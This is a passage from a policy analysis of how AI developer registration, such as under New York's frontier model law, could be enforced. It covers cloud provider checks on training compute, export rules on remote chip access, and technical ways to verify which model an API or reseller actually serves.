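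The history of banking suggests that cloud providers would need to fear a penalty in order to comply. Egan and Heim write that US regulators didn't enforce the reporting rules for banks between 1972 and 1985, and that few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, reporting rose sharply.

### A check before a training run

Suppose a software company in Rochester, New York, asks a cloud provider for 30,000 chips for 100 days.

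The provider first establishes who the company is. Egan and Heim's list includes proof of incorporation, a tax number, the directors, and the beneficial owners, meaning people who control the company or own at least 25% of it. The provider compares these details with government registers. It also asks what the chips are for and whether the company will rent them to anyone else. The company should be able to collect all this quickly, because its bank will have asked for most of it.

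The provider next estimates the size of the job. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the order comes to about 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations, just over New York's threshold of 10²⁶. But the provider doesn't know how efficiently the company will use the chips. If each chip's top speed is 10¹⁵ operations per second, the company could perform at most 2.6 × 10²⁶. A cautious provider would use the top speed to decide which customers to question. At that speed, a customer with fewer than about 11,600 chips for 100 days can't reach 10²⁶ operations with this provider, so the provider can end the check there.

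The Rochester company is above that threshold, so the provider asks for its registration identifier or, in New York, its exact legal name. The company may instead truthfully answer that it doesn't need to register, perhaps because it is training many small models or its revenue is below New York's limit. The provider should get that answer in writing.

Cloud providers can usefully check registration before training starts, because New York requires a large developer to file before it trains a frontier model. A customer who looks up the finished product will catch a developer that ignored this rule months too late.

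The provider then confirms the registration with the register. Unlike most buyers of AI, the provider already holds the company's incorporation papers and knows which bank account pays the bills, so it would be hard for the company to pass off another developer's registration as its own. The provider should also note when the registration expires, because a long training run could outlast it.

If the company isn't registered and gives no good reason, the provider can refuse to supply the chips until the company files. Heim and colleagues also suggest milder steps, such as limiting the number of chips during an investigation. If the provider only refuses, the company can go to another provider without the regulator ever hearing of it. A report to the regulator adds the missing name to its second list. A law should therefore require a report in every such case and let the regulator decide whether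 the provider must also refuse.

A provider could do some of this today by requiring registration in its contracts. It has little commercial reason to, because it could lose an order worth tens of millions of dollars to a provider that doesn't require it.

### What a provider sees without reading customer data

Cloud providers promise their customers privacy and normally can't look at the code or data they run, but they can still learn a good deal without that access. The table summarises the assessment by Heim and colleagues.

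| Information | What it can reveal | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, internet addresses | Who the customer is | Much of it, yes |
| Chips ordered and hours billed | The most computing power the customer could have used | Hardly at all |
| Electricity use and traffic between machines | Whether the job looks like training | Partly, probably at some cost in speed |
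| How hard each chip and its memory are working | The same, in more detail | Partly, probably at some cost in speed |
| Code and training data | What the customer is training | Providers don't normally see this |

A large training run has a recognisable pattern. Tens of thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate for weeks and exchange data with one another in regular ways, but send little to the internet. A finished chatbot, by contrast, receives questions and sends out answers all day.

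It is less certain that software could recognise the pattern reliably. Heim and colleagues cite a classifier that was 95% accurate at identifying which of ten model designs an AI job used, but researchers had mostly run those jobs themselves, on a small range of hardware. Real customers are more varied, and some would try to hide what they were doing. Even a 5% error rate would produce many false alarms if frontier training runs were rare. If a provider had 1,000 large jobs in a year and ten were frontier training runs, a classifier with that error rate would flag nine or ten of the real ones and about 50 others.

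The provider should first ask the customer about a flag, and report the customer only if the answer is unsatisfactory. For a first pass, billing records are better evidence than the classifier because they are very hard to falsify.

From this information, a provider can tell that a registered company is probably training a very large model, but not whether it is the model in the company's register entry or one the company hasn't disclosed. Heim and colleagues think secure hardware might eventually let a customer prove such details without showing its code to anyone.

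### Developers that the check would miss

The most serious gap is that some of the largest developers own their data centres instead of renting from a cloud provider. Google, for example, both trains frontier models and rents out computing power. Heim and colleagues argue that a company shouldn't escape the rules by calling its own use internal, and that its data centre business should keep the same records as any other provider. That is sensible, but the company would then be reporting on itself, so the check would no longer be independent. An inspector would have to compare the records with something outside the company's control, such as its electricity bills or chip purchases.

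These companies are also the least likely to go unnoticed. A regulator in New York already knows that Google trains AI models. A check by cloud providers would be more useful for little-known companies, which are also more likely to rent computing power.

A developer could also divide a run among several providers so that none of them sees a job above the threshold. If the Rochester company rented 10,000 chips from each of three providers, each would calculate a maximum below 10²⁶ and would not ask about registration. Bank customers do the same when they split a large deposit into small ones to avoid the US requirement to report transactions above $10,000, and Congress has made this a crime.

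In 2024 Heim and colleagues wrote that training a large model required chips in the same place, which would have made it very difficult to split the training across three companies. Splitting it may be getting easier. The US rule of November 2026 adds up computing power across "linked data centers" that share their work, so officials evidently think training across several data centers is possible.

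Providers could catch a split run by comparing customer lists, but Egan and Heim warn that US antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell each other, and they ask the government to publish guidance. Reporting large customers to the regulator would be simpler, because the regulator could add up the totals without any provider seeing another's list. For this to work, the reporting threshold would have to be well below 10²⁶, perhaps a tenth of it, which would bring more customers under scrutiny.

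The provider's customer may be a broker that rents the chips to someone else. Egan and Heim want providers to investigate such arrangements where relevant. If there are two or three brokers in a chain, each would have to pass on the name of its customer, and any broker that didn't would hide the developer from the provider.

Finally, a developer can rent computing power abroad. A provider in a country without a registration law has no reason to ask whether a customer is registered in New York, and may be unable to share customer details even if it wanted to. Both papers conclude that the scheme needs other countries to adopt it, and Heim and colleagues acknowledge they haven't worked out the legal side.

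### Objections about privacy

Customers can reasonably object to telling a cloud provider what they are building, because several of the biggest providers develop AI models themselves or have invested in companies that do. A start-up that declares a 100-day training run to such a provider may be telling a competitor when to expect its next model.

Egan and Heim reply that the scheme uses information the provider already has, such as the number of chips and how they are connected, and never requires access to code or data. Heim and colleagues add that the scheme would affect only a few companies, and that privacy laws such as the EU's mainly protect individuals.

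These replies answer most of the objection. However, the identity checks collect personal information, including the home addresses and dates of birth of a company's owners. The statement of purpose is also new information, and it is the most commercially sensitive. A registration check could omit this statement if the developer has already described its plans to the regulator. The provider would then need only the developer's identifier and a yes or no from the register.

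Another risk is that a government could use the records for purposes other than checking registration. An official who can see who rents large amounts of computing power, and can have it switched off, has some leverage over companies the government dislikes. Heim and colleagues recognise the risk of overreach and recommend that providers keep most records themselves and release them only when the law requires it. A law could go further and list the purposes for which officials may request them.

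Foreign customers may object most strongly. Egan and Heim worry that heavy-handed rules would push these customers to providers outside the United States, where the US government would not see their computing use.

### What US law requires now

The United States came close to adopting much of this in 2024. In an October 2023 executive order, President Biden directed the Commerce Department to make cloud providers identify their foreign customers and report those that trained highly capable models. The department proposed such a rule early in 2024. In September it proposed a second rule, requiring developers themselves to report regularly on training runs above 10²⁶ operations and on very large computing clusters.

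Neither proposal appears to have taken effect, though it is unconfirmed whether the department has formally withdrawn them. The repeal of Biden's order in January 2025 removed the main reason for the reporting rule. The cloud proposal was also based on an order that President Trump had signed in January 2021, so it could have survived the repeal. But it would have covered only foreign customers, so it would not have revealed unregistered developers in the United States.

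The US government has since returned to the subject because of China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that US rules prevented Chinese companies from buying the most advanced American chips but appeared to leave them free to rent the same chips in Malaysia or Singapore. In January 2026, a rule on chip exports to China (Federal Register, 2026) required, as a condition of sale, that the final recipient screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

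A much broader rule took effect on 19 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, wants to stop companies from getting around the chip restrictions through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips are going to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo.

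The rule treats computing power as significant above 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 is rated at a little under 16,000 units, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. At the speed assumed earlier, that many chips would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The rule therefore covers customers far too small to train a frontier model.

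According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters are expected to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns them. If the data centre won't provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before shipping. The rule also covers access through an intermediary. Data centres that already served the restricted companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

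This is close to the first half of the check on the Rochester company. The data centre has to find out who its customer is, who owns the customer and how much computing power the customer uses. But the rule depends on where the customer has its headquarters and doesn't cover whether the customer has registered as an AI developer. It is also aimed at data centres abroad, so it gives an American provider no reason to question an American start-up. Still, a data centre that has built a customer file for BIS could easily add a registration identifier to it.

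The rule may not last in its present form. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise that its export rules did not cover providing computing power as a service, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rules already covered such rentals. That is hard to reconcile with its earlier advice, or with its support for a bill that would give it the power to regulate them. When senators introduced their version of the bill in December 2025, Senator McCormick's office (2025) claimed that BIS had no authority to require a licence for remote access. A company challenging the rule in court would almost certainly cite all of this.

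The bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the government extend export controls to remote use of an American product when that use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The House passed it 369 to 22, according to Caixin's *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China’s Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). The Senate had not passed it by mid-November, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. If the next Congress takes up the bill, lawmakers may also have to settle which services count, since IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* criticises the Senate text for defining cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

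Another bill, the Cloud Security Act of June 2026, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse of their services to the Commerce Department (IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026)). Its sponsors said that companies needed legal clarity before they could report. That suggests American providers currently have no general duty to report suspected misuse, and that some may be nervous about doing so. Failing to register in New York probably wouldn't count as misuse under a bill about foreign adversaries, so a state that wanted providers to report unregistered developers would need its own law to protect the providers that did.

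### Other ways to find an unregistered developer

Chip sellers know where large numbers of chips went, including chips in a developer's own data centre. Investigators have used their records in the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers. US officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and checked Megaspeed's premises the next month, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The criminal investigation was still open in November 2026. Sales records can evidently help a regulator decide whom to investigate, but the investigation may take years.

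Chip sellers can also set conditions. Nvidia has said it will no longer sell AI chips to buyers that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies, NDTV Profit reports. In principle, it could also ask its largest buyers about registration. However, a regulator couldn't rely on Nvidia alone. JPMorgan put Nvidia's share of future computing agreements with leading AI developers at 39%, down from more than 80% in 2023–2025, as developers turn to their own chips and other suppliers.

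Regulators can use revenue, where it is public, to identify which AI companies are big enough for New York's law to cover. But a company may earn billions from AI by building on someone else's frontier model without training its own.

New York's attorney general is already encouraging whistleblowers. An engineer who works on a training run will usually know how many chips it uses and for how long, and a financial reward might persuade more engineers to come forward. Egan and Heim note that Congress increased the rewards for tips about money laundering in 2022. But a whistleblower risks losing a very well-paid job, and may hesitate to do so over a failure to register when nobody seems to be in danger.

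Incidents can also expose an unregistered developer, though only after the damage has happened. If an unknown model helps someone break into a hospital's network, investigators could use a cloud provider's records to trace the customer who trained it. The regulator would probably hear about the incident from the victim, because the duty to report falls on the developer, and one that has avoided the register is unlikely to report itself.

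### Testing a claim to be below the threshold

Once a regulator has found a developer, the developer may claim that its model took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Outsiders can rarely disprove this. Research groups such as Epoch AI estimate the computing power used to train individual models, but if the developer of a closed model publishes neither the number of chips nor the length of the training run, the estimate depends on guesses about both.

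Small uncertainties about a developer's chips and training time can multiply into a large uncertainty about its total computation. Suppose outsiders believe that a developer used between 20,000 and 60,000 chips for 60 to 120 days, at 3 to 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. Total operations could then be anywhere from 3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶, which is somewhere between well under New York's threshold and three times that threshold. An estimate this uncertain justifies sending the developer a letter, but not fining it.

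A model's abilities also don't show whether its developer crossed the computing threshold. Developers improve their methods every year, so a new model may have needed much less computing power than a registered model that performs equally well. New York also counts fine-tuning towards its total, so a developer that trained a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and then fine-tuned it with another 2 × 10²⁵ would cross the threshold during fine-tuning, possibly on a different provider's chips.

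Billing records are much better evidence, but they are mainly useful for confirming a developer's claim to be below the compute threshold. If a company rented 9,000 chips for 100 days, and each chip could perform at most 10¹⁵ operations per second, the total can't have exceeded 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations, so the claim is true provided the company had no other chips. If it rented 25,000, the maximum is about 2.2 × 10²⁶, and the claim may be true or false depending on how it used them. The regulator would then need the developer's own training logs, which New York's registration section doesn't expressly entitle it to see.

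## How can registration be checked when a model is reached through an API?

A customer using a model through an API sends a request with a model name and gets text back, but neither the name nor the text proves which model produced the response. Customers could fairly easily confirm that a provider has a valid registration, using the technology that already secures websites. Confirming that the registered model produced the response is much harder, and for most closed models a customer can't do it without the provider's help.

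### What comes between the name and the model

Suppose the hospital in Buffalo bought its assistant from a software company, which may buy access to the model from the developer, a cloud marketplace such as Amazon Bedrock, or a reseller. Any business in the chain could switch to a cheaper model, and the hospital has a contract only with the software company. *From Models to Services*, a Peking University review by Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), notes that a reseller's customers can't verify what it serves without some additional mechanism.

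Honest providers can also offer several models under one name, each of which might need its own register entry. This happens with automatic routing, where software decides which model should handle each request. For example, when OpenAI released GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, a router chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model.

Silent updates have the same effect over time. Some model names are aliases that the provider can move to a newer version at any time, while a dated snapshot is supposed to stay the same. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) measured the models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many providers, and had to leave out aliases and duplicates because the same weights could appear under several names. The hospital should ask its supplier to use a dated snapshot, since an alias can move from a registered version to an unregistered one without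 notice.

Researchers who test closed models have the same difficulty. Hadfield points out that they can't easily tell whether the developer modified a model after the test or which model handled a particular prompt.

### A certificate for a registered model

When someone visits a bank's website, the browser receives a certificate, a file that links the site's name to a public key. A certificate authority, an organisation that browser makers trust, has signed the file. The browser checks the signature and makes the site prove that it holds the matching private key. The bank keeps that key secret, so a fraudster who copies the certificate can't use it.

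A regulator could issue similar certificates for registered models, which would be much harder to misuse than China's filing numbers. The digital certificate that McKernon and colleagues proposed could work as follows:

1. The regulator signs a record containing the developer's legal name, its registration identifier, the model version, the developer's public key and an expiry date.
2. The provider sends this record to the customer. It also uses the private key to sign a random number that the customer has just chosen.
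3. The customer's software verifies both signatures, using the regulator's published key for the record and the developer's key for the random number.
4. The software asks the regulator whether the registration is still valid.

| Step | What it proves | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator's signature | The regulator issued the record and nobody has altered it | Whether the developer told the regulator the truth |
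| Signed random number | The provider holds the developer's key | Whether it runs the registered model |
| Status check | Nobody has suspended or withdrawn the registration | Whether that will still be true in an hour |

A cloud marketplace would not, and should not, have the developer's private key. The developer could instead sign a statement that a named cloud provider may offer a certain version of the model until a certain date. An unofficial reseller would not have this statement. The customer's software would follow the chain from the regulator to the developer to the cloud provider, much as a browser follows a chain of certificates.

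But an authorised reseller could still present valid documents and run a cheaper model. To prevent this, the developer could sign each answer together with the request, the model version and the time. A reseller that used another model couldn't produce the signature. The signatures would help the hospital's software supplier more than the hospital, because the supplier rewrites the staff's questions before sending them on and may edit the answers. They also wouldn't stop the developer from signing answers from an unregistered model.

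### Checking at every call

If buyers checked a model's registration status at every call, as Hadfield suggests they might, the register would have to handle a lot of traffic. A large buyer might make 10 million calls a day, or about 116 lookups a second. A thousand such buyers would make about 116,000 lookups a second, and every answer from the model would have to wait for the regulator's reply.

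A token is a signed statement that a registration was valid at a certain time, and it lets the buyer check far less often. If each token lasts an hour, the buyer needs only 24 a day, but could keep using a suspended model for up to an hour and make as many as 417,000 calls. With five-minute tokens, the buyer would need 288 a day and could make at most about 35,000 calls after a suspension. Five-minute tokens seem reasonable for an emergency system, and even an hour's delay is far shorter than the two weeks between E-Verify's reports of revoked work permission.

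Checking the register on every call would also show the regulator how much each business uses a model and at what times of day. Checks on website certificates had the same problem. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, switched off its status service in August 2025, partly because the queries revealed which sites people were visiting. It now publishes lists of revoked certificates instead.

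A list would work even better for frontier models, because there are few of them. The signed list of suspended models would usually be empty. Every buyer could download the same list every five minutes, so the regulator wouldn't learn who uses which model.

### When the register is offline

Buyers' software needs a rule for what to do when the regulator's servers fail, as they eventually will. If the software stops using a model whenever it can't confirm the registration, a fault at the regulator could shut down hospitals and banks that have done nothing wrong. If it keeps using the model, anyone who can block the lookup can keep a suspended model in use. Browsers have generally carried on when a status service didn't reply, which is one reason online checks of website certificates offered rather weak protection.

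The best rule is probably a time limit on old lists. Buyers would fetch a new list from the regulator every five minutes, but their software would accept an old one for up to 24 hours if the regulator announced an outage through a separate channel. If a new list didn't arrive and no outage had been announced, the software should alert a person at the buyer's company within minutes. This would prevent a suspended developer from gaining a day by blocking the buyer's connection to the regulator.

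Other organisations could also host copies of the list. They couldn't forge an entry without the regulator's key, but they could keep serving an old list, so each list should include its time of issue.

### Defining the same model

Certificates and lists confirm only that a registration is valid, not that the API serves the registered model. To check that, the customer first needs to know how much a model can differ from the registered one and still count as the same model. For example, providers often quantise a model, storing its parameters less precisely to save memory. The quantised copy gives slightly different answers and may be slightly worse.

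Zhou and colleagues call a service faithful if, for every request *x* in an agreed set, D(S(x), M\*(x)) ≤ ε. Here S(x) is the range of answers the service might give, with their probabilities, M\*(x) is the same for the model the customer contracted for, D measures the distance between the two, and ε is the largest distance allowed. The bill must also match the published price for the tokens (words or pieces of words) actually used.

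ε is the permitted difference, and someone has to choose it. A regulator that set it at zero would make providers register every quantised copy, while a generous limit could let a provider use a noticeably weaker model under the same entry. Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of standards and regulations and found that none covers this kind of faithfulness from the customer's side.

### Testing the answers

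An auditor without access to the provider's computers can only compare answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a test for this in *Model Equality Testing*. The auditor sends the same prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, collects about ten answers per prompt from each, and measures the similarity of two answers by counting how often they have the same token in the same position. The test statistic is the average similarity among the API's answers, plus the average among the trusted copy's answers, minus twice the average between the two groups. It should be close to zero if both groups came from the same model.

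The researchers set the test to raise a false alarm 5% of the time. At that setting, its median detection rate for changes such as quantisation was 77.4%. In summer 2024 they applied it to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, for less than $1 each, and found that 11 gave answers that didn't match those from Meta's published weights. Some of the 11 providers may have quantised the model or made a mistake in their settings, so the result doesn't show that all of them were cheating.

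The test is much less effective against a provider that tries to avoid detection. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) simulated a provider that used a quantised copy of the model for only some requests. When the copy wrote 20% of the answers, the test flagged the provider about as often as it would flag an honest one. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model. Asking the model its name is no better, because the provider can instruct it to give a different one.

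Later tests detect partial substitution better. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, scores how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it, using z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √Σσₜ². For each token, sₜ is how surprising the token is under the advertised model, Hₜ is the average surprise expected at that point if that model were writing, and σₜ² is the variance of that surprise. Honest providers' settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the auditor corrects for that shift and then counts the answers that still score above 3. If there are too many, another model probably wrote some of them.

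The company collected answers from 26 services it had classed as honest, and the false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. It then simulated providers that replaced 10% of their answers. With 200 requests, costing under 16 cents in API charges, the test caught at least 69% of these providers in 13 of 16 set-ups. In one of the other three, the substitute was an older release of the same model, and the test never caught it, even with 400 requests. Someone independent should repeat the work, since the company tested its own method on mixtures it had made itself. The auditor also needs the advertised model's weights, which rules out closed models.

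### What audits of resellers found

The most worrying results come from unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 services that sold access to well-known models, often to people in countries, such as China, where the developers don't offer it. Researchers had used these services in 187 academic papers. The team audited three of the services between September and December 2025, testing eight models on each.

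LLMmap identifies a model by sending it carefully chosen questions and comparing the answers with those of known models. In a test of 24 combinations of service and model, 11 failed the check. Two services sold a model as GPT-5 that looked more like GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, and one of them charged OpenAI's full price. In general, price did not predict quality.

A service could pass the identity test and still be much worse than the original. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed on all three services, yet it answered about 37% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% through Google's own API. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had limited the model's reasoning to save money. A hospital should therefore check how well a model performs the hospital's own tasks, as well as which model it is.

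Most of these resellers would also fail a company registration check. Only one of the 17 services had a valid corporate registration, and individuals who didn't clearly identify themselves ran 15 of them. Four had closed by the time the paper appeared. Looking up the company takes much less work than testing the model, so a buyer should do it first.

The three services aren't typical of the whole market. Zhang and colleagues left out official cloud services and marketplaces such as OpenRouter, where Bruckner found smaller differences. He compared pairs of providers that claimed to serve the same model, and in 10 of 34 pairs the answers differed about as much as answers from some pairs of different models. One company's supposedly proprietary model was statistically indistinguishable from an open-weight Qwen model. Bruckner warns that such results can have innocent explanations, but a regulator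 would have good reason to ask about this one if the company had registered the model as its own work.

### Why most alarms could be false

Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 services, of which 20 have substituted another model. If the test detects 80% of substitutions and raises a false alarm for 5% of honest services, it would flag 16 of the 20 and 49 of the 980 honest ones. About three-quarters of the 65 flagged services would therefore be honest.

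These error rates are realistic. Zhang and colleagues tried both tools on six services they had set up themselves. Gao and colleagues' test caught about 81% of substitutions with a false alarm rate of 4.7%, and LLMmap caught 95% with a rate of 3%. Even LLMmap would wrongly flag 29 of the regulator's 1,000 services, more than the 19 it would correctly flag.

Testing the flagged services again would help if the errors were random. A second test with 80% detection and 5% false alarms would leave about 13 guilty services and two innocent ones. But an honest provider with unusual settings is likely to fail the second test for the same reason it failed the first. The regulator should use a different kind of test the second time, ask the provider about its settings, and avoid publishing the names of services that have failed only once.

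A failed test is stronger evidence against a service that was already suspicious. If half of the 1,000 services had substituted a model, as may be true of some unofficial resellers, the same test would correctly flag 400 services and wrongly flag only 25.

### Testing a closed model

Auditors need a trusted copy of the model to compare with the one served through the API. For a closed model, the nearest substitute is the developer's own API. Auditors can use it to check a reseller, but not to check whether the developer itself is serving the version it registered.

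A regulator could collect reference answers from a model when its developer registers it, then compare them with the answers the API returns. Bruckner's method would make this cheap, as his whole study of 165 models cost $34.44. He asked each model for one-word answers, such as a random number between 1 and 100, in four languages. Models favour some answers over others, and the pattern differs from model to model. When asked in English, Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47, while Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time. When the test is set so that both error rates are equal, it wrongly rejects 7.3% of genuine models and wrongly accepts 7.3% of impostors.

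The regulator could keep its questions secret and later repeat them through an ordinary customer account. If the answers had changed, it could ask the developer whether the register entry was out of date. It would need new reference answers after each update, so it would also learn how often the developer updates the model.

The method is less reliable when the reference answers come from a different provider, because each provider runs the model slightly differently. Bruckner also had to exclude models that always reason before they answer, including OpenAI's o-series, so the method may not work for some of the most capable models, which a frontier register is meant to cover.

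### Attestation by secure hardware

Attestation is the most promising way to check model identity, because it doesn't rely on the model's answers. Some recent chips can run software in a protected area that the computer's operator can't read or alter. When the software starts, the chip measures what has loaded and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The customer verifies the signature before sending any data.

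To connect this with a register, the developer would file a hash of the model's weights. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes completely if the file is altered. The developer could disclose it without revealing anything useful about the weights. The customer would then compare the hash in the attestation with the one in the register. New York's supervising office could probably add these hashes to its disclosure statement.

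The customer's encrypted connection would have to end inside the protected area. Otherwise a provider could show the attestation from one computer and send the request to another. If the provider uses a router, the customer also needs an attestation for the router's software and for every model the router can send requests to.

Attestation no longer takes much computing power. In a 2025 test on one Nvidia H100 chip, Cai and colleagues found that a small model lost about 3% of its output speed when handling 64 requests at once and 15% when handling one at a time. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested larger models on Nvidia's newer B200 chips and found a loss of about 1–3% with well-configured software, but 30–40% with some standard software. They work at Confidential.ai, so they may have an interest in a low figure,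 though they report that Nvidia independently reached a similar result. They didn't measure the overhead of the attestation step itself or test whether the protection was secure.

The bigger technical problem is that the largest models run on many chips at once. According to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), a customer using several Nvidia Blackwell chips together can verify each chip's secure mode, but attestation doesn't yet cover the software and routing tables that connect the chips. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) describes a system for providers without the latest chips, in which a secure processor checks results from an ordinary, untrusted AI chip.

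A hash is also much stricter than a statistical test. If a developer changes a single parameter, the model's hash will no longer match the register, so the developer would have to file a new hash for every update and quantised copy. Filing could be automatic, but the regulator would then have to decide which updates need closer review.

Customers also can't introduce attestation by themselves. Zhou and colleagues assessed 50 defences and found that every hardware or cryptographic protection against a dishonest provider needed that provider's cooperation. A large buyer could demand attestation in its contract, but small firms would probably need a law requiring it.

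### Mathematical proof

A provider can use a cryptographic proof to show that an answer came from a particular set of weights without revealing them. It first publishes a code that commits it to the weights. After running the model, it calculates a proof that the answer follows from those weights and the customer's request. The customer can verify the proof quickly and doesn't have to trust a chip manufacturer.

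These proofs take far too long to compute. In 2024 a research system called zkLLM needed up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards. At that speed, the buyer with 10 million calls a day would need about 104,000 computers running around the clock. Faster systems have followed, but proving every answer from a frontier model still looks impractical.

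Proving a random sample of answers would take much less computation than proving all of them. The provider would sign every answer as it went out, and an auditor would later choose 100 of the day's 10 million calls and ask for proof that the registered model had answered them. If the provider had used another model for 10% of its answers, the chance that all 100 came from the registered model would be about 1 in 38,000. The provider would have to keep records of every call until the auditor had chosen, which some customers might dislike. The sample wouldn't catch a provider that substituted the model for only one small customer, unless the auditor sampled each customer separately.

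### API providers' checks on their own customers

API providers also check the businesses that build on their models. In April 2025 OpenAI began requiring organisations to verify themselves with a government identity document before using some of its models through the API. Each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. In September 2025 Anthropic banned sales to companies that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by businesses based in places where it doesn't offer its products, such as China. The ban applies wherever the customer operates. Either company may have changed its rules since.

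Neither rule requires a customer to have registered its own service, but a provider could easily ask whether it has. A company building an app for the Chinese public could supply its online number, and one building a hiring tool for Europe could supply its reference in the EU database once the database opens. The provider could look up either in a few minutes and refuse access if it found nothing. This would help check whether the register is complete, because the provider already has a list of businesses that use its models. It would achieve little in New York, where businesses that only deploy someone else's model don't have to register.

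A check at sign-up can do little about unofficial resellers. OpenAI doesn't offer its API in China and warns that it may suspend accounts that resell access there, according to Zhang and colleagues, yet resellers were openly selling its models. Of the 17 services, 11 used open-source software, or versions of it, that can manage many API keys and redistribute access to them. To OpenAI, such a reseller may look like an ordinary busy customer. The identity document belongs to whoever opened the account, who may have no connection to the people sending the requests.

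Providers rarely know what a customer's product does. A company could describe its hiring tool as a writing assistant and say it doesn't need to register. The provider could compare the description with the requests it receives, but many business customers pay for privacy and would object.

The largest API providers also have a conflict of interest, because they sell finished products that compete with their customers'. A provider could use missing paperwork as an excuse to cut off a rival. A law requiring these checks should therefore limit the provider to asking for a registration identifier and looking it up, and should give the customer time to correct a mistake before it loses access.

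## What can be checked once a model's weights are public?

Once a model's weights are public, auditors can test an API against their own copy of the model, but the model's use becomes much harder to monitor. Anyone can run the model privately, and when they do, no API provider counts the requests or knows who sends them.

Suspending a model's registration does not recall copies that people have already downloaded, so a regulator has most of its power before release. McKernon and colleagues propose that developers register a model before deploying it and state whether it is open source, so officials would at least know which models they could never fully switch off.

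### Who a register could name

The original developer is the easiest to identify because it normally releases the model under its own name. A company that modifies the model may rename it and not disclose its origin, so a regulator can identify that company only if it registers or someone traces its product back to the original model. A company that only runs a downloaded copy may leave no public trace.

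New York's list would usually include only the original developer, if it is large enough. China's lists can also include a company that offers someone else's model to the public.

### From release to resale

Suppose a company registers a model, publishes its weights and files a hash of them with the regulator. A hospital that downloads the weights can calculate the hash itself and compare it with the one on file. A match shows that the hospital has an exact copy.

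A volunteer then compresses the model to 4 bits per parameter, which cuts it to about 100 gigabytes and lets it run on cheaper machines. The model's answers barely change, but its hash no longer matches the original's. Even saving the same parameters in another file format would change the file's hash, though a regulator could avoid that by hashing the parameters in a fixed order. If the volunteer names the tool and settings, an auditor can usually repeat the compression on the original and get the same result.

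Next, a software company in Leeds fine-tunes the original model on contracts and court rulings. Nobody can reproduce the fine-tuning without the company's training data. The company sells API access to the model under a new name, and a reseller renames it again. The reseller's customers don't have the original model's name or a file to hash.

| Stage | Does the hash match? | Best evidence of origin | Whom a register could name |
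|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Yes | The hash | The Lyon developer |
| Compression | No | Repeating the compression | The developer, and perhaps the volunteer's username |
| Fine-tuning | No | Comparing weights, or answers if the weights are secret | The developer, and the Leeds company if it files |
| Resale | There is no file to check | Comparing answers, or the supplier's records | The reseller, if the law covers services |

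A register of hashes could help websites block exact copies of a suspended model. But anyone could evade the block by changing a single parameter, so a failed match doesn't show that a model is unrelated to the registered one.

### Testing whether one model descends from another

If the Leeds company published its weights, an auditor could compare them directly with the original's. Training starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately have largely unrelated parameters, even if they share a design. Fine-tuning usually changes each parameter only slightly, so a fine-tuned model's parameters still resemble the original's. A company could hide the resemblance by shuffling the order of the model's internal units, which doesn't affect its answers. A good test therefore has to compare features that don't depend on that order.

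Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, developed a test for when the auditor has only the answers. The auditor sends the same *T* short prompts to the suspected parent *f* and the suspected descendant *g*. The prompts are random, and the auditor avoids any whose next word is easy to guess. The similarity of the two models is the share of prompts on which their first tokens agree:

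μ = (1/T) Σ 1[f(xⱼ) = g(xⱼ)]

Each match counts as 1 and each mismatch as 0.

No fixed value of μ proves descent, because unrelated models also agree on some prompts. The auditor also measures how often *g* agrees with several control models that are not its ancestors, and reports descent only if *g* agrees with *f* significantly more often than with any control. A correction for the number of comparisons keeps the risk of a false alarm by chance at 5% or less.

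For example, the Leeds model might agree with the Lyon model on 620 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 480. That gap is more than six standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation. If heavier retraining had reduced agreement with the Lyon model to 500 prompts, the gap would be less than one standard error and the test would not detect a link between the two models.

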